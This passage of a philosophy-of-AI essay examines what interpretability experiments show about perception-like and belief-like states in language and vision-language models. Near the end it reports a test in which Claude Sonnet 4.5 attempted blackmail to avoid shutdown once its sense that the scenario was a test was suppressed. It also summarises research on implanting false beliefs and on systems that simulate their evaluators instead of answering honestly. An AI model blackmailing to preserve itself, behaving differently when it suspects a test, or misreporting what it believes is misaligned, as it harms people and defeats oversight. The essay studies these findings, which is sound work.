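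The problem was widespread in their other small networks too. Fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, but only up to about four functions. Part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks. Language models may face stronger constraints because they have so much to learn, but someone who thinks the problem disappears in large models would have to show why.

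On a common approach, an algorithm explains a network if researchers can map the network's states onto the algorithm's variables so that intervening on a state has the same effect as intervening on the matching variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves more generally that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm fits any network that solves the task if the map can be as complicated as we like. In the paper's experiments with non-linear maps, the effects matched more than 80% of the time even in networks with random weights, so a good match can come from the map rather than from anything the network has learned.

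Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but deny that it makes all such explanations worthless. Their example is a task in which a network sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, in that both match or both fail to match. An obvious algorithm is

B₁ = whether the first pair matches
B₂ = whether the second pair matches
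C = whether B₁ equals B₂.

In an earlier experiment, researchers could not find groups of units in a trained network that played the roles of B₁ and B₂, but they found suitable states after rotating the activation space. A rotation is a very simple map, so there is less danger that the map itself supplies the structure attributed to the network. Geiger and colleagues add that a useful explanation should predict what the system does with new inputs. If a child who learned the task with shapes and faces applies the same method to pairs of arrows, we have reason to say that her internal state represents sameness, and not just sameness of faces.

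Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as if it matched, and so gives the wrong answer. If the network implements the algorithm above, the state corresponding to B₂ misrepresents the pair. But another algorithm, which replaces B₂ with "the pair matches, or it is this one odd pair", describes the network perfectly, and on this description the state is correct. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might prefer the first algorithm because it is simpler, because it predicts more, or because a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and corrects it. These are good reasons, but they don't come from how well the algorithms match the network, since the second matches it better.

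### From causal role to content

Interpretability experiments can show what activations correlate with and what changing them does. These findings describe a state's role, and a theory of content determination has to say what the state represents given that role. A standard example in philosophy is a frog that snaps at passing flies and also at small pellets thrown past it. Philosophers can agree about everything that causes the frog's visual state and everything it causes, and still disagree about its content. Karen Neander's theory emphasises what the system that produces the state responds to, which suggests that the state represents a small, dark, moving thing and is correct about the pellet. Ruth Millikan's theory emphasises what the systems that use the state need, which suggests that the state represents food and is wrong about the pellet.

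Whether a difference in role brings a difference in content also depends on the theory.

On a purely **informational theory**, a state represents what reliably causes it or correlates with it, regardless of what the network then does with the state. Two states that carry the same information can therefore share a content even if one helps the model to compare colours and the other helps it to draw conclusions. But states with different causes can differ in content. Williams (2025) observes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that people often talk about absent, future or fictional things. The sentence "the patch is red" may therefore correlate less reliably with the patch's colour than a picture of the patch does. A defender of the state view who accepts this theory would have to show that the sentence carries the information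 reliably enough.

On **consumer-based theories**, a state's content is roughly whatever must be true for the processes that use the state to do their job in the normal way. For example, one process in a network might pick out ripe tomatoes while another writes captions. If both need the tomato to be red, the states they use can share the content that it is red, even though the processes have quite different effects. If the caption needs only "red" but the other process has to distinguish shades of ripeness, the contents differ. So on these theories, a difference in role affects content only when it changes what must be true for the processes to succeed.

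According to **structural theories**, a set of states represents a domain by mirroring the relations within it. Williams discusses a study by Abdou and colleagues (2021), who gave language models colour words such as "violet" and "turquoise" and compared the activations with a standard map of how colours look to people. Similar colours produced somewhat similar activations, although the models had learned only from text. Williams warns that such correspondences are easy to find and prove little. This one could be a coincidence, or the activations might mirror patterns in how people use the words, which mirror the colours. The correspondence gives the states content only if the system exploits it, meaning that the system's success at some task depends on how good the correspondence is.

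Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, comes closer to this standard. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which researchers altered the activations that encoded a square of the board, and the model's next move changed to suit the altered position. The encoding therefore influenced the model's moves, though later research suggests that the model relies on many local rules rather than one coherent picture of the board.

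On a structural theory, two sets of states that exploit the same relations can share content, whatever else they do. If one set exploits distances between hues and the other exploits only the boundary between red and not red, their contents differ. Someone who agrees with Heck that a state's content should reflect the structure that explains its behaviour may go further and say that the contents differ in kind. But a difference in kind does not follow merely from perceptions getting their content from structure and beliefs getting theirs from correlation. One person can learn from a map that a village has a church, and another can learn the same thing from a friend.

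**Conceptual-role theories** say that a state's content is, or at least is determined by, its relations to other states, especially the inferences it takes part in. If the whole role counts, any difference in role makes a difference in content, so no perception has the same content as a belief. This gives the content view little support. The contents of perceptions and beliefs would not differ in *kind*, since all content would depend on role. Two people's beliefs that it is raining would also differ in content if one of them drew an extra conclusion from that belief. Millière and Buckner mention this as a well-known problem for the theory, because any change in one part of the network of concepts threatens to change the meaning of everything else.

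A more moderate conceptual-role theorist can distinguish the part of a state's role that makes it a belief from the part that makes it about rain, and only the second would affect its content. Others hold that meaning has two components, a role and a reference. Harding mentions that Ellie Pavlick takes this approach to language models and uses a causal theory to fix reference. On a two-component theory, two states can differ in role and still refer to the same property. Whether they share a content then depends on whether "content" covers both components or only reference, which experiments on the network can't settle.

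### A constructed example

The model and results in this example are invented. A vision-language model is given an image of a coloured patch beside a sample of a single hue, and it answers three questions. The first is whether the patch matches the sample, and the second is whether the patch is red. The third is whether a box is empty, given that the patch shows the box's colour and that all red boxes are empty. Hues between 345° and 20° on the colour wheel count as red. An early state, E, encodes the patch's hue to within 1°. A later state, L, encodes only whether the patch is red.

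A linear probe recovers the hue from E with a typical error of 1°. No probe can recover more about the hue from L than whether it is in the red range. A simpler probe for "red or not" is right 98% of the time on E and 99% on L, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes of the same design cannot learn random labels for the hues, so memorisation does not explain these results.

The researchers then take the "red or not" probe they trained on E and apply it to L without retraining. It is right only 51% of the time. When they first transform L's activations with a fixed rotation fitted on different patches, its accuracy rises to 97%.

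Finally, they run the model on a 12° patch beside a 12° sample and copy in state E or L from a run with another patch. The table shows how often each answer changes.

| State copied in | "Does it match?" | "Is it red?" | "Is the box empty?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| E from a patch of 15° (red) | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| E from a patch of 40° (orange) | 97% | 95% | 94% |
| L from a patch of 15° (red) | 1% | 0% | 0% |
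| L from a patch of 40° (orange) | 2% | 96% | 95% |

We can learn a good deal about role from these results. The model uses E to match colours and, apparently by way of L, to decide whether the patch is red. It uses L for judgement and inference but not for matching. E is perception-like. L has one feature of a belief-like state, since more than one task relies on it, but the current picture still drives it.

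The contents are less clear. E carries the information that the patch is 12°, and therefore also that it is red, so an informational theory needs a rule for choosing between them. Fred Dretske, who developed one of the best-known theories of this sort, said that a state carries a piece of information in *digital* form if it carries nothing more specific about the matter, and otherwise in *analog* form. L carries the information that the patch is red in digital form, and E carries it in analog form. Dretske thought that the step from perception to thought converted information from analog to digital form. On a consumer-based theory, E might even have two contents, because the process that matches colours needs the hue to be 12° while the process that leads to L needs only a red hue. A structural theorist would want another experiment to test whether the model makes more mistakes with hues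 that are closer together in E.

E has a content that L lacks, however we settle these details. But as with the two red swatches, a more specific content need not be a different kind of content.

The next table adds some further possible results. "State view" here means the stronger version, which rules out a difference in kind of content.

| Result | How the state view reads it | How the content view reads it | Which view it favours |
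|---|---|---|---|
| E distinguishes hues that L does not | E has a more specific content of the same kind | E has another kind of content, which is also more specific | Neither |
| The probe transfers from E to L only after a rotation | The vehicles differ, which is irrelevant to kinds of content | The vehicles differ, and the contents may differ in kind too | Neither |
| Disabling a component that the model reuses for red things removes L but leaves E intact | L requires the concept *red* and E does not | The same, and the kind of content L has explains why | Neither, though it supports what they agree on |
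| The model learns concepts of single hues, L comes to encode hue to 1°, and every process that uses E or L needs the same thing to be true of the patch | E and L share a content but differ in role | They differ in some way that these needs do not reveal | The state view, on a consumer-based theory |
| E and L both encode hue to 1°, but the model exploits distances between hues only in E | The structure belongs to E's vehicle | The structure belongs to E's content | The content view, on a structural theory that counts exploited structure as part of the kind of content |
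| E and L lead to different inferences | Their roles differ | Their contents differ | Neither, because even a strict conceptual-role theory gives a difference in content but not in kind |

The fourth result would support the state view only if combined with a version of the third. The researchers would have to disable the component that the model uses to reason about 12° and find that L no longer encodes that hue while E still does. Otherwise, E and L might have the same content, and either both or neither might require the concept.

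The fourth and fifth results could also occur in the same model. After the model learns names for the hues, every process that uses E or L might need the patch to be exactly 12°, while only the processes that use E depend on 12° being closer to 15° than to 40°. On a consumer-based theory, E and L would then have the same content, and the state view would be right about them. On a structural theory like the one in the table, their contents would differ in kind. Two researchers who each accepted a different one of these theories could agree about every probing and patching result, and repeating the experiments more precisely would not reduce their disagreement.

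## Belief-like states in language models

A language model has to represent the content of the sentence "Lyon is the capital of France" in order to correct it. It may represent the same content when a user asks it to imagine that Lyon is the capital, or when a character in a story thinks so. The model does not have to treat the claim as true in any of these cases. So under any theory of content, a researcher who has found a state with the content that *p* still has to show that the model relies on *p*.

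### Accounts of belief

How a researcher should look for beliefs in a language model depends on what belief is. On a representational account such as Fodor's, a belief is an inner representation with the right functional role, so the researcher can look for that representation inside the model. On a dispositional account, to have a belief is just to be disposed to act, and perhaps to think and feel, in certain ways. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs if we can make good sense of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Dispositionalists and interpretationists do not require any particular structure inside the system.

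In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply these accounts to language agents, programs that combine a language model with files that store its observations, goals and plans. In 2023 Park and colleagues placed several such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's starting description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent went round the town inviting every resident and asking what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that these conversations would be very hard to explain without mentioning the goal. They suggest that the agent's belief that *p* is a sentence in its memory file that says that *p*, and that its desire for *p* is a sentence of the form "You desire that *p*".

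The sentences alone cannot distinguish desires from beliefs, because "You desire that there be a party" is a declarative sentence and might only express a belief about what the agent desires. Its functional role makes it work as a desire, because the program supplies it to the planning step as a goal.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that belief requires both internal representations and dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have the representations, but consider the evidence about dispositions inconclusive, partly because a model's outputs may not be stable enough for goals to explain them.

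Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think we can avoid this uncertainty. As Millière and Buckner describe their argument, we can reliably tell when a chatbot has answered a question, and answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, so we can ascribe these to the chatbot without examining its internal workings. This argument doesn't settle the matter, because a sceptic will deny that "answer" has all its usual implications when we apply it to a chatbot.

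Eric Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience among the dispositions that make up a belief. On his account, a system with all the other dispositions but no conscious experience would be a borderline believer. That possibility is a reason to speak of belief-like states in networks.

The choice between accounts of belief also affects the dispute between the state view and the content view. If a belief is only a pattern of dispositions, there may be no single vehicle whose content researchers can compare with that of a perception-like state. A philosopher could still ascribe content to the whole pattern, but a probe could not test that claim directly. In most experiments on belief in language models, researchers look for a vehicle, even when they use the model's dispositions as evidence.

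### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which Millière and Buckner summarise as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy means that the representation tracks the truth. Coherence means that the model does not mark both a claim and its negation as true. Uniformity means that the same method of decoding the representation works across subjects, such as geography and chemistry. Use means that the model relies on the representation to produce its outputs.

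Accuracy and use are close to Harding's conditions of information and use. An activation that represents grammatical number can satisfy both without being a belief. Coherence and uniformity are further conditions that we would expect beliefs in particular to meet. A person can believe things about any subject she can think about, so a vehicle that marks claims as accepted should do so whatever the claims are about.

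All four standards come in degrees. People have false and inconsistent beliefs, so it is unreasonable to demand perfect accuracy or coherence from a network. But a researcher who relaxes the accuracy standard too far can no longer tell a false belief from a faulty probe. It is therefore best to test a probe on claims that the model has had every opportunity to learn.

Belief also comes in degrees, and these are hard to measure. Millière and Buckner report three problems that Keeling and Street (2025) raise. A model's stated confidence can vary because its choice of words is partly random. Asking the same question many times doesn't solve this, because the user controls how random the choice is. The probabilities the model assigns to words are more stable, but a 90% probability of the word "yes" is not obviously a 90% degree of belief in a proposition. The model might divide its probability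 between "yes" and "certainly" while being equally confident in what both express.

### The attitude as well as the proposition

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argues that researchers should aim to interpret networks in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. One of his challenges for the field is "thought logging", which means recording a system's relevant attitudes over time. Each entry in such a log would need both an attitude and a proposition, for example

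(believes, that the door is locked).

A list of active concepts is not enough to show what a model believes. The concepts *door* and *locked* might both be active when a model believes that the door is locked, wants it to be locked, or is wondering whether it is. They could also be active because a cupboard is locked and its door is red. To identify the belief, researchers would have to find out how the concepts combine and what the model does with the result.

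Chalmers allows the attitudes to be *generalised* ones that lack some features of human belief and desire. As Millière and Buckner explain, this lets researchers look for explanatory states without first settling whether language models have minds. Standards like Herrmann and Levinstein's are still needed, because without them a log could list as a belief any claim that the model had only read.

### Directions that separate true from false

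A natural candidate for the attitude is a feature shared by all the claims a model accepts. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark gave language models simple statements about where cities are, what Spanish words mean and which of two numbers is larger. As in steering, they computed a direction by subtracting a model's average activation for false statements from its average for true ones. Probes based on such directions often worked on subjects outside their training data, as uniformity requires. Adding the direction to the activations for false statements made the models more likely to label them true, and subtracting it from the activations for true statements had the opposite effect. This is some evidence that the models use the direction, although labelling a statement is a narrow task.

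Coherence has been a harder standard to meet. Levinstein and Herrmann tested other popular probes for truth and found, according to Millière and Buckner, that the probes did worse than chance on negations of their training statements. A probe that ignored the word "not" would behave this way, because it would call "Paris is not in France" true. The probes might have learned to detect a feature that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

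Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered another explanation in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). They found that an activation depends on two directions, roughly as

x ≈ m + t·g + t·n·q.

Here m is an average for the subject, t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and n is +1 for a positive statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g separates true from false in both kinds of statement, while q reverses for negations. A probe trained only on positive statements learns g + q. On negated statements, truth moves the activation along g − q instead, and the probe's score changes by an amount proportional to

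(g + q)·(g − q) = |g|² − |q|².

If q is longer than g, this is negative, and the probe gets the negations backwards. So a probe's failure does not show that the model lacks a coherent representation of truth, because the researchers may have trained the probe on too narrow a set of statements.

A direction that passed all these tests could still be part of either the attitude or the content. On the attitude reading, g marks *p* as accepted, much as Fodor's computational relation makes a representation a belief. On the content reading, the model represents the further content that *p* is true, as it might represent that *p* is surprising. To support the attitude reading, researchers would have to show that adding the direction makes the model reason from *p* when nobody has asked about truth. For example, after they mark "Lyon is the capital of France" as true, the model should direct tourists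 who want to see the French parliament to Lyon.

### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues gave models false claims and measured how deeply the models came to believe them. They tested whether a claim affected answers to questions several steps away. For instance, a model that has learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square should also change its estimates of how planets move. They also tested whether the model still held the claim after being challenged and after scrutinizing it, and whether probes found the claim represented like the model's genuine knowledge.

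Further training on many artificial documents written as if the claim were true often produced deep belief, but stating the claim in the prompt or directly editing a few of the model's weights did not. Belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle even after this training, and probes could distinguish these claims from genuine knowledge.

These tests are better evidence of belief than a single correct answer, because a model could learn to repeat a sentence without drawing any conclusions from it. The first two tests measure dispositions and the probes measure representations, so when the results disagree, a dispositionalist and a representationalist could reach different verdicts on whether the model believes the claim. The doubts about truth directions also apply to the probes, so agreement among all three measures is more convincing than the probe results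 alone.

A brittle implanted fact and a well-established one can have the same content. The difference Slocum and colleagues measured is mainly in the claim's role, meaning how widely and firmly the model relies on it. Their experiments are therefore useful for studying belief, but they do not test whether belief has a special kind of content.

### Representing what someone else believes

Suppose Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and Bob secretly replaces the coffee with tea. A model that understands this story represents that Carla believes the cup contains coffee. The model itself should not believe that the cup contains coffee, since in the story it now contains tea.

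In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash and colleagues studied how the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct keeps track of what characters in a story believe. They gave the model short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink and may or may not see what the other does. They then transplanted activations between runs on different stories to find out which information the model used to answer questions about a character's beliefs.

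Prakash and colleagues found that the model marks each character, container and drink with its order in the story, and combines these markers at the word for the drink. When asked about a character and a container, the model uses the matching markers to find the right drink and then retrieves its name. The researchers call each such retrieval a lookback. If, according to the story, Bob can see Carla, the model uses a separate marker for this relation to retrieve information about what she did, and adds it to what Bob believes.

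A language model may represent *coffee* in the same way whether the cup contains coffee or Carla only thinks it does. A probe for "the cup contains coffee" could therefore respond in both cases, and a researcher who read its output as a belief would attribute Carla's mistake to the model. The complete contents still differ. "Carla believes that the cup contains coffee" includes "the cup contains coffee" without implying it, just as "if it rains, the match is off" includes "it rains" without implying that it will rain.

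Representing a cup as containing coffee also plays a different role from representing Carla as believing that it does. In the first case, the model should predict that anyone who drinks from the cup will taste coffee. If the model represents only Carla as believing this, it should predict that she will be surprised when she drinks. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need to ask about both the cup and Carla, and to change the vehicle for her belief without changing the one for the actual drink.

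A model can accept something as true *in a story*, and use it to answer questions for as long as the story lasts, without believing that Carla, Bob or the cup exists. A state is more plausibly a belief if the model also relies on it after the user changes the subject.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

A model may rely on information in some tasks but be unable to use it in others. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with a person who can describe her shopping plan but not the processing that keeps her upright. It introduces the study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also by Gurnee and colleagues, which is mainly about Claude Sonnet 4.5.

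Gurnee and colleagues began by measuring how a small change in an activation would affect what the model says, now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ they averaged these effects over a thousand prompts, which gives a matrix

J = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)], with t′ ≥ t,

where h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and position t. They multiplied J by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for tokens. The result contains one direction for every token in the vocabulary. A small push along the direction for "spider" is, on average, the most efficient way to raise the score of the word "spider". Because of the averaging, the direction picks out a general readiness to use the word, and not just the way one prompt leads to it.

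To read an activation, the researchers rank the tokens by how strongly the activation points in each token's direction. Usually, at most about 25 of these directions are active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be built by adding together a few of these directions.

When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" ranks high at intermediate layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider direction with the ant direction changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

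The same swap can also affect different tasks. After the researchers exchanged France for China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked for each. Across 16 tasks involving countries, months, animals and numbers, the swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and badly for numbers. These results are good evidence of reusable representations for some concepts, but not for all the concepts the model can name.

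Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the version that covered the most layers, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but it judged whether a review was positive and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

### The same information outside the J-space

The model also uses information that does not pass through these directions. In one experiment, researchers gave it a Spanish passage that never named the language, then swapped the Spanish direction for the French one throughout the question that followed. The model identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in its language, answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect when someone had inserted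 a French sentence. The pattern was the same across eight passages.

The test was repeated with the character count that the model uses to decide where to end a line. While the model was only continuing a text, it broke the lines in about the right places, although hardly any numbers appeared in the J-space. When asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the J-space. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not move the line break.

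In a further experiment, the researchers split the model's representation of each concept into a J-space part and a remainder. To get each representation, they recorded the activation just before the model responded to "Tell me about" the concept, and subtracted an average over other concepts. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the resulting vector's variance. The model was then asked to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts put the substitute concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders, scaled to the same size, did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers stopped the change from spreading to the J-space.

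The contrast was initially smaller for the unspoken step in two-step questions. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers held the relevant J-space directions fixed, swapping the remainder changed the answer as intended in only 6% of trials.

These results show that information in the J-space is available for reporting and for a wide range of inferences, while information outside it can guide more routine processing. This is a difference in role, and the results do not show a difference in kind of content. Naming the language as Spanish and continuing the passage in Spanish both succeed only if the passage is in Spanish, so on a consumer-based theory the states behind them can share that content. The part of a concept's representation outside the J-space might also have other contents, since it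 makes up most of the vector and nobody has established everything it represents.

The experiment with Spanish is also close to the test suggested by the functional-role answer to Bermúdez. Interfering with a reusable representation of Spanish changes what the model concludes about the language but does not impair its ability to respond to Spanish text. A defender of the state view can say that only drawing conclusions about the language requires the concept *Spanish*. She would still have to show that the interference disabled the model's general ability to think about Spanish, since swapping one language for another may only redirect that ability.

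### Available but not believed

A model need not believe the information in its J-space. When researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first at several layers. The model was thinking about oranges in some functional sense, but it had no claim about them to accept. Researchers can even inject a concept and have the model report it.

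Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method lists concepts without showing how they fit together. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" fits both the thought that spiders have eight legs and the question of whether they do. The method therefore supplies neither the complete proposition nor the attitude towards it that Chalmers's log requires.

Changing the concepts can still provide evidence about attitudes. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant that learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space while the model read the prompt. Removing a set of directions for such words reduced how often the model said that the scenario was a test from 71% to 3%. It then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. The model therefore seems to have relied on the information that the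 situation was artificial, both in its reasoning and in deciding what to do. This is closer to belief than anything in the example about oranges, although in most runs the model still refused, for ethical reasons, to blackmail anyone.

The study also has some bearing on whose beliefs these are. When the model was prompted to play another character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high at the start of its reply. They did not when it spoke as Claude, or in the version of the model without the later training that makes it an assistant. So the network may represent that it is playing a part while it says what the part requires.

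### What the impossibility result assumes

If a model has beliefs, developers might hope to train it to report them. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano and colleagues asked how to do this when the beliefs are about things the developers cannot check. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove that certain kinds of training cannot guarantee that a model reports its beliefs.

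They represent a system's beliefs as a causal model of its environment, which assigns a probability to each value of each variable. Let A be this model and let o be what the system observes. When someone asks about a variable Y, the answer y is honest if and only if

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = z | o) for every other value z.

Under this definition, an honest answer is the system's best guess. If a weather-reporting system assigns a probability of 0.4 to sunshine and 0.3 each to rain and fog, its honest answer is "sunshine", even though it assigns a probability of 0.6 to other weather. We would hardly say that it *believes* the sun is shining, so the definition covers guesses as well as beliefs.

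Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that judges whether computer code is correct, trained on examples that engineers have labeled correctly. The system could learn to report whether code is correct or what the engineers would conclude. These two policies give identical answers during training, but different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineers to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluators would make mistakes somewhere outside the training examples, and the training method does not favor any of several equally capable systems, it *may* produce one that simulates the evaluators. If the evaluators' mistakes already occur in training and follow a pattern that the system can learn, every sufficiently capable system will simulate the evaluators.

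The result for perfect training labels is about what the method can guarantee, not how likely a dishonest system is. Training might favour honest systems, perhaps because they are simpler. The result also applies only to methods that select systems by their behaviour. Evidence from a system's activations could give grounds for preferring an honest system to a dishonest one, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. But the evidence would have to distinguish truth from what people judge to be true, and a probe trained on human labels could fail to do so, just as the system does.

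The stronger result about learnable mistakes also assumes that a system responds optimally to every possible change in its environment, and that its answers affect nothing in that environment except its reward. No existing model meets the first condition, so the theorem describes an ideal limit.

The proofs assume that the system has beliefs, so they cannot show that a language model has any. Friedl and colleagues say they want to avoid a controversial stance on this. The result also doesn't imply that beliefs are undetectable in principle. Even a dispositionalist can distinguish an honest system from one that simulates its evaluators, because the two are disposed to behave differently on the code with subtle faults. But the developers do not see this difference in training, and when it appears they cannot tell which answer is right.

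Finally, Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. This excludes a system that sorts things into categories people have no concepts for. If the developers asked such a system about a variable missing from its model of the world, the definition of honesty would not apply, because the system would assign no probabilities to the possible answers.

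## Perception-like states and how they compare with belief-like ones

Three kinds of state in a vision-language model might count as perceptual: the activations of its image encoder, the vectors at image positions inside the language model, and the language model's internal states as it processes text. All are perception-like in the minimal sense, because current input drives them and later processing uses them. They resemble perception more closely if they also carry finer detail than the model can put into words, and if the model's stored knowledge does not alter them.

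### Which states are most like perceptions

The activations of a separate encoder come closest to perception-like states, because they are isolated from the user's question and the language model's knowledge. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, checked that changing one image leaves the Qwen3-VL-8B encoder's output for a second image unchanged. Encoders also hold a lot of detail. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports that linear probes on the encoders of two small models could solve a puzzle about two circles and count line crossings in a chart with at least 99.47% accuracy. Vision-language models often fail such tasks when answering in words.

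An encoder computes properties of a scene from pixels. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested whether models can judge the slant of a textured surface, and probed the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B layer by layer. The vectors for the raw patches held almost no information about slant (R² = 0.031), so the encoder has to work it out. The study traces the models' wrong answers to the point where vision meets language, not to the encoder. The rest of the model can also use what the encoder produces. *SAVERA* (2026) cites experiments by Pach and colleagues in which intervening on an encoder's sparse features changed what the language model wrote.

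The encoder is shaped by its training, which often involved captions. But human vision also has built-in assumptions, such as that light comes from above, and we still call its results perceptions.

The vectors at image positions inside the language model are harder to classify. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that the information they carry about how to divide an image into objects and regions builds up over the first two-thirds of the layers and then drops steeply. Meanwhile, the model adds stored knowledge to them. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens, which translates an intermediate activation into the word it would produce if it were the final one. In the model Gemma3-12B, a vector from a photograph of the singer Jungkook gave unrelated words for about thirty layers, then "Jungkook", and later "BTS", the name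 of his group. The photograph doesn't show what group he belongs to, so the model learned that elsewhere.

Instructions can change these vectors as well. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) found that the model marks the objects a prompt makes relevant, and that later layers amplify whichever of their attributes matter for the task. This is a mild failure of insulation, because it resembles someone attending to colours while looking for a red cup more than it resembles a belief about cups changing how they look.

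The division of labour between encoder and language model isn't fixed either. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) describes experiments that limited how much an image's vectors could draw on their context, and the language model largely made up for the loss. It is therefore better to classify states than components, and a vector at an image position may be perception-like in an early layer but not in a late one.

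When a model reads text, some early states are perception-like, such as those that register which word occurs or how many characters are on the line. The state that results from reading "the patch is red" is less clearly perception-like. It depends on the current sentence, but also on what the model has learned about the word "red", and the sentence doesn't specify a particular hue. In a person, we would distinguish seeing the print from understanding the claim.

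A model's answers are poor evidence that any of these states produced them. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered well-known visual illusions so that the correct answer changed, and many models still gave the old answer. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) mentions that models sometimes describe images they were never given. To show that a state depends on the input, researchers have to change the image and check that the state itself changes.

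### Seeing and reading the same thing

If seeing a spider and reading about one put a network into the same state, that would seem to show that perception and thought can share a content. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the written word "spider". All of these inputs were images, so the unit connected different kinds of image. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to text as well as photographs.

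Later work suggests that the sharing between images and text is less complete than it seemed. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) found that sparse autoencoders often learn one direction for a concept in images and another for the same concept in text, and it proposed pairing the corresponding directions. Using the paired features to find the right caption for an image gave a correct first choice 16.0% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the best rival method.

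A direction in activation space can also have similar effects on text and images even when the activations for the two lie in different regions. Researchers had previously found that vectors derived from text could steer the images a model generated, but that vectors derived from images steered its text poorly. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports transfer both ways in models that generate text and images, despite a clear gap between the two sets of activations.

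In one of its examples, a vector for low image resolution made the model write shorter text and express uncertainty. Text has no resolution, so the vector may represent something more general, such as a lack of detail. A shared effect is evidence of some shared content, but not necessarily of the content the vector was named for. These experiments also concern generating pictures, and a direction that helps the model draw something may not be active when the model processes a picture of it.

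A defender of the state view can treat the shared features as cases where one content plays two roles. This assumes that the shared feature carries the whole content of both states, or at least all the content that determines what kind of state each is. A defender of the content view will deny this. Schmidt and Peacocke both allow perception to have some conceptual content, so a feature for *spider* could be the conceptual part of a visual state that also has a nonconceptual part, such as the arrangement of the legs.

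Separate directions give the content view little support. Like a probe that transfers only after a rotation, they show that the vehicles differ, which matters to the content view only if a vehicle's geometry helps determine what kind of content it has.

A better comparison would look at what the model does with each state. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that visual and textual tasks use largely separate circuits. This is a difference in role, which both the state view and the content view can accept.

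### Detail that never reaches the answer

An image encoder may represent visual detail that the language model fails to use. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this detail is lost. They tested models that combined the language model Vicuna with one of four image encoders, whose weights stayed fixed while the rest of the model was trained. The models answered multiple-choice questions that mainly require visual perception. In one task, a dot marks a point in the first image, four dots mark points in the second, and the model has to choose which of the four matches the point in the first image.

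Fu and colleagues also answered the same questions directly from the encoder. For the dot task, they chose whichever of the four points had the most similar activations. Finally, they gave the model a blank image. The results for the encoder DINOv2 were as follows.

| Task | Encoder read directly | Model's answers | Model's answers, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same part on different objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
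| Same point in two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
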